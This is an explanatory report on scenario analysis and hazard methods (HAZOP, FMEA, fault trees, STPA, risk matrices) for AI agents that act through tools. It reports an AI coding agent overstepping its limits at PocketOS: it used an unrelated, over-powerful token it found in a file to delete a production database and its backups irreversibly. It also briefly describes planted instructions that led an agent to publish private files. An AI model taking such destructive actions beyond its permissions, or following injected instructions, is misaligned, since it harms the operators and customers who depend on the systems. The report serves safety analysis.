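# Scenario analysis of AI actions before deployment

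## What is a scenario analysis of an AI action?

Scenario analysis of an AI action means writing down, before an AI system acts, what it might do, how each course could cause harm, what it could do instead and which safeguards would help. It also means recording what happened afterward. It is needed once a system can change things outside a chat window, for example by deleting records, sending email or moving money. Most of the method comes from safety engineering and from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 is the kind of event the method is meant to catch.

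### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database (the live one its customers depend on) and the backups. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a test version of the system, when it met a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command to delete the storage volume that held the production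 data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. After he published his post, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

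Much of the relevant information was on record beforehand. Railway's documentation page *Backups* included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Months earlier, in the Railway forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a user named tlonny had worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too, and another user suggested keeping a copy offsite. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway acknowledged afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS had also put explicit safety rules into the agent's project configuration.

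Other facts were missing. Crane says that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He also says that Railway offered no narrower kind of token. Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, the agent could read a file containing a token with far more power than its purpose required. It is less clear whether the agent had any grounds for thinking the volume belonged to staging alone. When asked to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed, but Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns without really understanding consequences, so its explanation is weak evidence about why it issued the command.

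Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* notes that many users on X put some of the blame on PocketOS itself. The relevant facts were in different places: the backup rule in Railway's documentation, the instant deletion in its API, and the token on a PocketOS machine. They are easy to connect in hindsight, but probably nobody would have listed "agent deletes a volume to fix a credential mismatch" in advance. A person could still have asked "What could a program holding this token do, and could we undo it?" without foreseeing that route or having any theory of how the agent would behave.

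### The terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions through tools such as a database, a browser or email. A *candidate action* is one of the things the agent could do in a given situation, including doing nothing or asking a human. At PocketOS, one candidate action was to stop and report the credential mismatch.

*Harm*, called a *loss* in some methods, is an outcome that the people affected want to avoid. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm in bad conditions. The over-powerful token was a hazard the whole time it was in the file, but it harmed nobody until the agent used it. Analysts distinguish hazards from harm because an operator can find and remove a hazard before it causes harm.

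A *scenario* describes a chain of events that leads from an action, in stated conditions, to an outcome. Several short ones appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Without the conditions (broad write access, and orders accepted from anyone), the scenario would say only that "the agent deletes the logs", and a reader could not judge how probable the event is or what would stop it.

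*Likelihood* is how probable a scenario is in the stated conditions, and *severity* is how bad its outcome would be for the people affected. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, cites three definitions of *risk* from standards and guidance documents: the possibility that an undesired event will occur, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the combination of the probability of a harm with its severity. This report uses the third from here on. It suits the analysis of actions best because a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster call for different safeguards.

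A *mitigation* is a measure that makes a harmful scenario less likely or less severe. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. An agent can still send the command, so the change mostly reduces severity. A token that worked only for web domains would have reduced likelihood. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation. Here it includes a deletion that nobody notices within 48 hours.

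### The five steps

The analysis proceeds in this order, though in practice people go back and forth between the steps:

1. List the scenarios: for each candidate action, write down how it could lead to harm and in what conditions.
2. Judge them: estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and note how firm the estimates are.
3. Compare the actions, with doing nothing and asking a human among them.
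4. Choose mitigations for the action that comes out best, and state the residual risk.
5. Record the outcome beside the prediction, so that the next analysis starts from better estimates.

Much of this is ordinary risk management. Under ISO 31000, an international risk-management standard that Koessler and Schuett follow, risk assessment consists of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and its results inform decisions about treating them. Listing scenarios corresponds to identification, judging them to analysis, and choosing mitigations to treatment. Comparison fits less neatly, because risk evaluation determines whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment, and a plan can pass that test even if nobody has considered a safer way to do the same job. The Five Eyes agencies do ask for a comparison on a large scale. In their guidance, they urge organisations to consider other solutions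 for repetitive tasks, including eliminating low-value processes, before turning to an agent.

No single standard defines the five steps together. In this report, "scenario analysis" covers a family of practices, including established engineering methods such as HAZOP (hazard and operability study), FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Others use the term more narrowly. Koessler and Schuett, for example, apply it to only one of the ten techniques they recommend or encourage, a way of identifying risks by reasoning forward from the present. For AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the relevant standards immature. So if a company reports only that it has done a scenario analysis, readers can't tell which of the steps it took.

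### Three scales, and what counts as pre-deployment

The broadest analysis covers a whole deployment, including the agent, its tools and permissions, and the organisation using it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend threat modelling at this stage, which means working out in advance who or what could cause harm and how. For PocketOS, it would have been useful to ask which credentials the agent could reach and what each one gave access to.

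Analysis can also cover a class of actions, such as "delete records". The analyst works through the scenarios once and turns the result into a rule that forbids every instance, allows it, or requires a person's approval. The deny lists and hard constraints in the Five Eyes guidance are rules of this kind. What such a rule covers depends heavily on how the analyst defines the class. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted after the event prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the destructive command went to a cloud provider's API. A class defined by effect ("anything we cannot undo") would have covered both. Even then, the rule would have been text for a model to follow. Crane concluded that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to be built into the API and the tokens.

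The narrowest analysis concerns one action, checked just before it runs. By then an analyst can know the exact target, the systems that depend on it and the age of the last backup, none of which could have been known months earlier. But there is too little time to hold a meeting over each command, and a person watching a screen would have been too late at PocketOS, so the system has to hold each command until the check is complete. The checks that the agencies recommend include mandatory human approval and a second agent that validates new tasks against policy before execution.

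Deployment here means the moment when the agent gains access to the live system. An analysis of a whole deployment or a class of actions is pre-deployment if people finish it before then. A check on a single action is not strictly pre-deployment, since the agent is already at work, but people have to decide beforehand what to check for and when the check must stop the agent. Such a check is part of the same practice but uses more recent information.

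Work done before deployment also becomes outdated. In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at initial deployment, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments. It is best to treat a new tool or a wider permission as a new deployment.

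### What it is not

Long-range scenario planning about AI is also called scenario analysis and uses some of the same reasoning. Koessler and Schuett discuss it as a way for companies to think about catastrophic risks, which they loosely define as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Planners imagine how the world might develop over years, whereas scenario analysis of an action starts from a specific thing an agent could do with its tools. The outcomes of that action usually come soon enough for someone to check the prediction.

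Benchmark tests measure how a system performs on a fixed set of tasks. Their results can help in judging likelihood, and scenarios can suggest what to test, which is how the Five Eyes agencies connect the two. But a model's benchmark score contains no information about a token in a particular company's files. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive first responded to the deletion by saying that it should not have been possible and that "We have evals for this" (evals are tests of a model's behaviour). Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of this kind for Railway's own assistant, but the agent at PocketOS was a different product and called an old API endpoint directly.

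Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, or to break into it. It produces observed failures, which are better evidence than imagined ones, and a team that finds a new failure should add it to the list of scenarios. But red teaming can only cover what the team thinks to try on the system it is testing, and a finding does not by itself show which alternative action would have been safer. Some failures, such as the one at PocketOS, also happen without an attacker.

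### The database example

The sections that follow return to one invented case. A company's AI agent must repair a faulty customer table in a live database. Some of the entries are wrong, and the company's application goes on reading from the table and writing to it while the agent works. The agent has four candidate actions:

- (A) delete the table and rebuild it from backup;
- (B) edit the table in place;
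- (C) repair a copy and swap it in;
- (D) leave the table alone and call an engineer.

Each option for fixing the faulty customer records could end well. Deleting the records and rebuilding them from a backup is simple if the backup is recent and sound. Editing them in place avoids a rebuild but changes live records as it goes. Working on a copy leaves the original intact until the swap, though customers may change their details in the meantime. Calling an engineer also has consequences, because the faulty entries stay in use until somebody comes.

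Option A has a disputed precedent. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let its AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder. Amazon rejects that account, blaming user error (a misconfigured role) and saying that the event affected a single cost-tracking service in one region. An analyst considering option A doesn't need to decide whether this was an AI failure, because the condition to write down is the same on both accounts, namely that the permissions in use allowed more than anyone had intended. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, as The Stack reported.

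## How does one list the ways an action could go wrong?

Analysts can start from an action and work forward to its consequences, or start from a harm and work backward to its possible causes. Working forward can turn up harms that nobody had thought of, though people often stop at the first or second consequence. Working backward leads them to causes several steps away, but only for harms they already have in mind. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques when an issue is new and uncertain, as is usually the case with a newly deployed agent.

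### From the action to its consequences

The simplest forward method is to ask what-if questions, which chemical companies made a standard form of safety review. The team writes down the steps of an action and asks at each step what would happen if something departed from the plan. In option A of the database example, the agent deletes the faulty customer table and rebuilds it from backup. The team might ask what happens if a customer changes her address while the table is missing. The answer is already a usable scenario, in which the application has nowhere to save the new address and the customer sees an error or, worse, a confirmation of a change that was never saved.

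The results depend heavily on who asks the questions. *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, an essay by Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), suggests three places to look for better ones. The first is the record of past incidents with similar systems. After the PocketOS deletion, for instance, a team might ask, "What if the backups disappear along with the data?" The second is the team's own assumptions, such as that nobody uses the customer table at night, which the team can change one at a time. The third is the people who will use the system, who can write their own stories of good and bad outcomes. Customer-service staff, for example, probably know better than any engineer which records they can't do without for an hour.

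HAZOP replaces free questions with a fixed list of words. Engineers at the British company ICI developed it in the 1960s for chemical plants. The team splits a process into steps and states what each step is supposed to do. It then combines that intention with each guide word to form a deviation, such as "more flow" in a pipe, and looks for the deviation's causes and consequences. For option A, the intention is that the agent deletes the faulty table and then loads a sound copy from the latest backup. Seven of the usual guide words give these scenarios:

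| Guide word | Scenario |
|---|---|
| No | The agent deletes the table and then loses its connection, so no rebuild follows. |
| More | The agent deletes the customers row by row, and a rule in the database deletes each customer's orders too. |
| Less | The backup dates from last night, so everyone who signed up today disappears. |
| Part of | The rebuild brings back the records but not the access rules, and every employee can now read customers' addresses. |
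| Other than | The agent deletes a table with the same name in another database, where nothing was wrong. |
| Early | The agent deletes the table before checking the backup, and then finds that the backup will not load. |
| Late | The rebuild runs on into the morning. Customers whose records are not back yet open new accounts, and the table ends up holding them twice. |

A thorough team would apply the seven words to the deletion and the rebuild separately, which makes fourteen questions, several of them uninteresting. The team also has to interpret the words. In a pipe, "more" can mean more flow or more pressure. In a database, it could mean more rows, tables, time or permissions, and each choice leads to a different scenario.

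More fundamentally, HAZOP looks for departures from an intention, so it can miss cases where the intention itself is wrong. Suppose the fault in the customer table is a week old and the latest backup contains it. The agent can then delete the table and rebuild it exactly as planned, but this restores the same wrong entries. A sharp team might notice the problem when considering "other than", but the procedure doesn't direct them to check for it.

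FMEA starts from the parts of a system instead of the steps of a process. The United States military introduced it in 1949 to study the reliability of equipment. The analyst lists each part, the ways it can fail, and what follows from each failure. Two rows for option A might look like this:

| Part | Function | Failure | Cause | Effect | When somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup file | Hold a sound copy of the table | The file is incomplete | The disk filled up during the last backup | The rebuild stops partway, and many customers can't log in | During the rebuild, after the deletion |
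| Restore program | Load every record | The program skips some records without reporting an error | It cannot read an old date format | Some customers are missing, and their orders have no owner | Perhaps weeks later, when a customer complains |

The last column is the most useful here. An engineer could find the incomplete file before the deletion by loading it on a test machine, and the skipped records by counting rows before and after. Worksheets usually also have columns for scoring each failure.

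But FMEA has no natural place for the loss of customers who signed up today, because no part failed. The backup ran on schedule, the delete command deleted what it should, and the restore program loaded every record in the file. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, illustrates this gap with two overlapping circles, one for failures and one for unsafe events. FMEA covers failures, including harmless ones, such as a restore program that crashes before the agent has deleted anything. The slide puts HAZOP in the overlap, among scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe. That placement seems a little too narrow, since applying HAZOP's guide word "less" revealed the lost sign-ups, which involved no failure.

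### From the harm to its causes

The Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa devised the fishbone diagram to find the causes of defects in manufactured products. The analyst writes an undesired event at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as people, equipment, methods and environment. Along each bone, the analyst keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?". Koessler and Schuett give the example of a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, and one cause of the mismatch is that somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

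In a fishbone diagram for the database, the head could be "customer records are gone for good". Under "methods", the team could write that the backup would not load. Nobody knew this because nobody had tested the backup, and nobody had tested it because testing backups was not anyone's job. A team that started from the agent's delete command would have been unlikely to find that last cause, because it is well outside anything the agent does.

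Fishbone diagrams are quick to draw, but if the team leaves out a category, it also misses the causes in that category. The diagram also can't show causes that reinforce each other. Suppose customers who can't log in keep retrying, the retries slow down the rebuild, and the slower rebuild locks out more customers. The diagram can only show this loop as separate items on separate bones.

Fault trees add logic to the same backward reasoning. Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works down through gates: an AND gate where several events must all happen, and an OR gate where any one of them is enough. For permanent loss of the customer records, call it L, the agent must delete the table (D), and there must be no usable backup. The backup is unusable if it is corrupt (B₁), if it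 is too old (B₂), or if it was deleted along with the table (B₃). So

L = D AND (B₁ OR B₂ OR B₃).

Multiplying this out gives three minimal combinations that produce the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets: D with B₁, D with B₂, and D with B₃. Each requires two events, but the events in the third pair may not be independent. On Railway's platform, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, so if the table and its backup are stored that way, one command deletes both, and D causes B₃. If an analyst gave each event a chance of 1 in 100 and treated them as independent, they would calculate a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the pair, when the true figure is 1 in 100.

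An analyst can draw the link into the tree only if they know about it. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) traces this weakness to the way traditional methods study a system's parts separately and then combine the results, which works only if the parts behave independently and act the same alone as together. Koessler and Schuett add that fault trees, and event trees (their forward-looking counterpart), reduce everything to events that either happen or don't. A partial recovery, such as a table with 80 per cent of its customers restored, doesn't fit either description well.

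### STPA and the calendar agent

Some accidents happen without any part failing. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought the ferries in Washington State to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as every car parked on a moving ferry does. The device and the ferry both worked, but tow trucks had to pull the cars ashore.

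Nancy Leveson of MIT created STPA for accidents of this kind. According to the *STPA Primer*, it is based on systems theory rather than reliability theory. The analyst therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Someone or something gives commands, receives information back, and has to keep the whole system within limits. An accident can happen because a command was wrong for the situation, even if every part worked as commanded.

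An AI agent that calls tools fits this picture closely. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a small example, an agent that resolves clashes in a person's calendar. The agent can read all events and their details with `list_events`, change an event with `update_event`, and email people with `send_email`. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to one the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with a colleague, Bob, at the same time and asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock. The user agrees. With no attacker involved and all three tools working correctly, the agent moves the meeting and sends a notification email that discloses the medical appointment to the user's colleagues.

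Doshi and colleagues develop this example only as far as its losses and requirements. The hazards, the map and the grid below are an illustration that follows the handbook's rules, and another analyst would draw them somewhat differently.

In the first stage, which covers harms and hazards, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and restate each value as a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information (L1). The other attendees value prompt news, so another is late notice of a change (L2). Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent could overwrite or delete critical events, which gives a third loss, that the user misses or loses an important event (L3).

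Next come the hazards, each of which should describe something the designer can influence. In the handbook's example, the operators of a nuclear plant can't control the wind but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The designer of a calendar agent can't control what Bob does with an email, but can control what is in it. Three hazards are enough here:

- H1: somebody can read details of an event that the user has not agreed to share with them. [L1]
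- H2: an attendee has an out-of-date version of an event. [L2]
- H3: the calendar contains a clash, or an event at a time that the people involved can't accept. [L3]

None of these hazards mentions a tool or a malfunction. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazard descriptions such as "brake failure", because a team that names a faulty part this early will look only for faults in that part. They also warn against using "unsafe" in a hazard description, because the word defines nothing.

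*Stage two: who commands what.* The analyst maps every relationship in which one party gives commands to another, and notes what information comes back.

| Who commands | What or whom | Commands | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | New appointments, answers to its questions | Questions, proposed times |
| Agent | Calendar | `list_events`, `update_event` | Event details, confirmation of a change |
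| Agent | Email service | `send_email` | Perhaps a notice that delivery failed |

Strictly, `list_events` is a request for feedback, not a command. According to the handbook, confusing the two rarely matters much, because the same problem tends to surface at the next stage. The map already shows a gap, though. The agent receives event details from the calendar but no information about who is allowed to know them. In the published exchange, the user approves the new time but not the wording of the email.

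In stage three, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask in what circumstances the agent would cause a hazard by (1) not giving it, (2) giving it, (3) giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or (4) stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. With three tools and four types of unsafe action, the table below has twelve cells, each stating the circumstances that make that choice dangerous.

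| Tool call | Agent does not make it | Agent makes it | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | The user has just added an appointment that overlaps a meeting [H3] | The agent needs only the free hours, but gets every event's details just before it writes to a colleague [H1] | The user is still editing, and the list is out of date by the time the agent acts on it [H3] | Not applicable: a single request |
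| `update_event` | The user has agreed to a new time for a clashing meeting [H3] | The other attendees can't come at the new time [H3] | The user has not answered the agent's question yet [H3] | Not applicable: a single change |
| `send_email` | A meeting with other attendees has just moved [H2] | The text contains details of an event that the recipient does not attend [H1] | The meeting's original start time has already passed [H2] | Not applicable: a single message |

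The medical leak is in the bottom row, under "makes it". Its full description has the five parts that the handbook asks for: the agent (source) sends (type) a notification email (command) while the text contains details of an event that the recipient does not attend (context) [H1] (link to the hazard). The context is needed because sending an email is harmless in most circumstances. The handbook warns of two common mistakes. One is to write the result in place of the context ("sends an email that causes a leak"), which does not give a designer a specific condition to prevent. The other is to write what the agent believes instead of what is true. Wrong beliefs are causes, so they belong in stage four.

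The fourth column is empty because none of these commands has a duration. The handbook gives the example of a pilot who switches a brake computer off and on. Leaving the computer off for too long is dangerous, but the analyst finds that danger by asking what happens if the pilot doesn't switch it back on. If the calendar agent could also share the whole calendar with a colleague until further notice, the fourth column would have an entry, because the sharing might continue after the reason for it had ended.

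When a command includes a quantity, an analyst should also ask what happens if the amount is too large or too small, or if the change goes in the wrong direction. For example, the agent could move Bob's meeting by only thirty minutes and leave half of the clash in place.

*Stage four: the scenarios.* The analyst now asks why the agent would make each of these mistakes, and also why a sensible command might still turn out badly. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a template for this stage, because practitioners had told him that it felt improvised compared with the neat grid of stage three. He sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where the trouble enters. For the email to Bob, they might run as follows:

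1. The agent has the right information and decides badly. The calendar shows correctly that Bob is not part of the medical appointment, but the agent explains the change anyway, because its instructions tell it to give reasons when it moves a meeting.
2. The information is wrong or missing. The calendar returns the title of the appointment without any sign that it is private.
3. The command goes wrong on the way. The agent writes a message meant for the user alone, and an address book entry expands to the whole team.
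4. The receiving system responds badly. The agent's text is discreet, but the email service attaches a calendar file with the user's full schedule for the day.

The classes call for different repairs. Better instructions might fix the first but would not help with the fourth. To fill in the details, Thomas suggests asking people who know the system, which took under fifteen minutes in one real project. For more rigour, he has analysts go through a general model of a decision-maker and consider its responsibilities, how it decides, its beliefs, how it interprets new information, its internal state, and its other inputs. At a minimum, he wants them to consider both causes that involve a failure and causes that don't.

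His main example of the second kind is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As the lander descended, its legs unfolded and shook, within design limits, and sensors in the feet briefly registered a touchdown. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. According to Thomas, the software lacked a requirement not to cut the engines without an active landing signal, and the safety assessment missed the omission because it relied on methods that look for failures, such as fault trees. The missing requirement is fairly easy to see once someone has written down the scenario "the computer switches off the engines while the lander is in the air", but much harder to spot in a thousand pages of design documents.

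A finished scenario is a short narrative that links its causes. In one possible scenario for the calendar agent, the user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent reads both titles, neither of which is marked private. Because its instructions tell it to explain changes, it names the appointment when it writes to Bob. According to the handbook, the most common mistake at this stage is to list single factors instead, such as "title not marked" and "agent gives reasons". Neither factor looks alarming alone, and a list of them amounts to an FMEA.

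STPA also has limits. Its map shows commands and information, so it usually misses purely physical effects, such as a fire spreading between two machines that never communicate. Koessler and Schuett consider complexity the method's main drawback and note that it has no standardised procedure. Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Koessler and Schuett report that this advantage is still contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones.

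### Sequences of tool calls

Each cell of the grid covers one call, but the calendar leak involved three. It was reasonable for the agent to list the events, move the meeting and tell Bob about the move. The harm came from information that passed from the first call to the last. Doshi and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that an agent's risks lie less in single tool calls than in their combination. They cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them, both of which it had permission to do.

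An analyst who looks at the twelve cells one by one might fill in "`send_email`, makes it" with a wrong address or an offensive text and never think of the listing two steps earlier. So the grid needs further cells for calls in combination:

- `list_events`, then `send_email`: the email carries details from the list to someone who does not attend that event. [H1]
- `update_event`, then no `send_email`: the attendees go to the meeting at the old time. [H2]
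- `send_email`, then `update_event`: the email announces a new time, and the calendar then rejects the change. [H2]
- `update_event`, `send_email`, `update_event`: the meeting moves twice, and the attendees know only about the first move. [H2]

The handbook allows a command's context to include earlier actions, so in principle every item on the list fits in an existing cell, and none requires a fifth type of unsafe control action. The items are listed separately because people otherwise overlook them.

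Nobody can write out every combination of tools for a larger agent. Three tools make 9 ordered pairs and 27 ordered triples, counting repeats, while twenty make 400 pairs and 8,000 triples. The analyst has to choose which combinations to examine, and the two requirements that Doshi and colleagues derive can help. Under the first, notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user has authorised it. To check this, the analyst can trace paths from each tool that reads sensitive information to each tool that sends information out. Under the second, the agent must promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event. Here the analyst can look for any action that creates a duty to do something else, and ask what happens if the second action doesn't follow.

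The two requirements are also in tension. The email that leaked the appointment was one the agent had to send to meet the second requirement. If a team fixed the privacy problem by stopping the agent from emailing anyone after it had read the calendar, Bob would be waiting in an empty room at noon.

### What a full grid proves, and when to stop

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete" because they cover every possibility. At any moment, a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If it gives one, the command can be wrong for the situation, right but badly timed, or right and well timed but applied for the wrong length of time.

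This proves that there is no fifth column, but not that anyone has thought of every circumstance that belongs in a cell, which can hold several entries or none. Suppose Bob's meeting recurs every Tuesday, and `update_event` moves the whole series. The agent resolves one clash and creates ten. The cell "`update_event`, makes it" already had an entry about attendees who can't come at the new time, so counting filled cells would not have revealed that the recurring meeting was missing.

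Whole rows can be missing too. The grid covers the agent's commands, but the map also includes a user who gives commands, and the handbook treats human controllers like any others. A grid should therefore also cover the user approving a new time without checking who else it affects. If the team has left somebody off the map, such as an assistant who edits the same calendar, that person will have no row. The list of hazards may also be incomplete. If an analyst finds a dangerous command that doesn't lead to any listed hazard, the handbook advises them to suspect that one is missing from the list.

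Deciding when to stop is a judgment, and the methods offer only partial rules. With a fishbone diagram, the team stops asking "why?" when the answers are no longer useful. In STPA, an analyst who blames missing information must also explain why it was missing, because nobody can prevent a problem without knowing its cause. For example, "The agent did not know that the title was private" is unfinished until the analyst adds that the calendar has no field for marking a title private, a gap that somebody can fix. Thomas lets the depth depend on the project, so asking the experts may be enough for an early concept.

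A simple way to check whether a list is complete is to have two people list scenarios separately and compare the results. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The formula ecologists use to count fish in a lake then gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The two people have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that each scenario is equally easy to find, and two colleagues with the same training will tend to miss the same ones. A small overlap is still a reason to keep looking. When the team stops, it should write down what it left out on purpose, so that later readers can tell exclusions from oversights.

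CASMI's essay criticises organisations that answer questions about harm with "we can't anticipate everything" and then don't try to anticipate anything. Hammond agrees that no one can anticipate everything, and that his own three approaches won't find every problem. But he argues that a company that has looked for problems can no longer say it had no way of seeing one coming. This seems right, though it sets a low bar, since a company could meet it with an afternoon's work and a long document.

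### When the list is too long to read

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) describes work by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for the testing office of the US Department of Defense. The work covered language models that answer questions from a store of documents. Even experts found it very hard and slow to produce a reasonably complete set of hazards from scratch. Once a long list existed, the programme managers and users who had to set priorities could find it "overwhelming and repetitive".

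Their answer was to do the long analysis once and present a short version of it. They combined STPA with published lists of AI risks and reduced the result to six scenarios:

- a malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content;
- a user puts the system to an unauthorised use;
- the system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless request;
- poor output goes undetected;
- the user can't correct poor output;
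- the user relies on the system too much or too little.

Each of the six failures comes with questions for discussion. For undetected poor output, the team asks whether the stored documents contradict each other and how users will judge whether an answer is good enough. A team starting a new project can adapt the six failures to it.

A list this short loses detail. The calendar leak would probably come under "unacceptable content in response to a harmless request", and a reader couldn't tell from that phrase that the problem was an email sent after a listing. The six scenarios are also about people reading answers, so a team with an agent that acts through tools would need its own short list. For making one without losing the detail, the handbook advises keeping to about seven to ten hazards, splitting them into sub-hazards only where necessary, and tagging every unsafe command with the hazard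 it leads to, like the [H1] in the grid above. A manager can then read three lines about the calendar agent, and an engineer can follow the H1 tag to the listing and the email.

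## How are the likelihood and severity of a scenario judged?

Analysts judge the severity and likelihood of each scenario to decide which deserves attention first, since a finished list gives one line each to a leaked medical appointment and a meeting moved by half an hour. Most begin with broad categories because few people could put a figure on "the agent deletes the wrong table", but a team can usually agree that it is unlikely and serious.

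### Severity, likelihood and the matrix

A well-known set of categories comes from the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the safety standard for American military programmes. It has four severity categories, and an accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria. The main ones, leaving aside environmental damage, are:

| Severity | Injury | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
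| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

Likelihood has five working levels, from "frequent" to "improbable". A sixth, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and the standard forbids anyone to claim it on the strength of training or warnings. A risk matrix then combines the two judgments:

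| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating has consequences. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, for example, a representative of the system's users has to agree formally.

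Suppose the company in the database example would lose $2 million if its customer records disappeared for good, and the team considers the likelihood remote. That scenario is rated "medium" on the matrix. Losing the last day's sign-ups is also rated "medium", because it might cost $30,000 (negligible severity) but happens at nearly every rebuild from a nightly backup (frequent likelihood).

Before using such a table, the team has to check that the dollar bands fit its organisation and decide what the likelihood refers to. The bands suit the Pentagon, where a loss of $900,000 is marginal, but the same loss could close a small software company. The standard lets programmes adapt the categories with formal approval. It also describes each likelihood level twice, once for the life of a single item and once for a whole fleet, and agents need a similar distinction. A mistake that occurs once in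 10,000 commands sounds remote, but an agent that issues 400 commands a day will make it about every 25 days.

For software, the standard largely avoids using likelihood. It says the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from historical data. Analysts instead combine severity with how much control the software has. The highest control category is for software that can act before anyone could detect the problem and intervene. The next is for software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to work. Greater severity and control require more rigorous design and testing.

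These categories describe software that controls hardware, but they fit AI agents fairly well. Railway's old API, which deleted volumes immediately, would put an agent in the highest category, and the 48-hour undo period would move it down one. Assigning these categories doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves.

### The risk priority number

Analysts who use FMEA often score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, on occurrence (how often it happens) and on detection, where 10 means that nobody is likely to notice in time. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. With invented scores, the two failures in the database worksheet might come out like this:

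| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup file is incomplete | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| The restore program skips records without reporting an error | 5 | 3 | 9 | 135 |

The skipped records come first because they could go unnoticed for weeks. That ranking seems sensible, and a matrix with only likelihood and severity as axes would not have produced it.

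The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the team gives an occurrence score of 4 to failures that happen once in 1,000 rebuilds and 2 to those that happen once in 100,000. Failures with half the score are then a hundred times rarer. Very different failures can also get the same result, as when a disaster scored 10 × 2 × 3 and a nuisance scored 3 × 5 × 4 both get 60.

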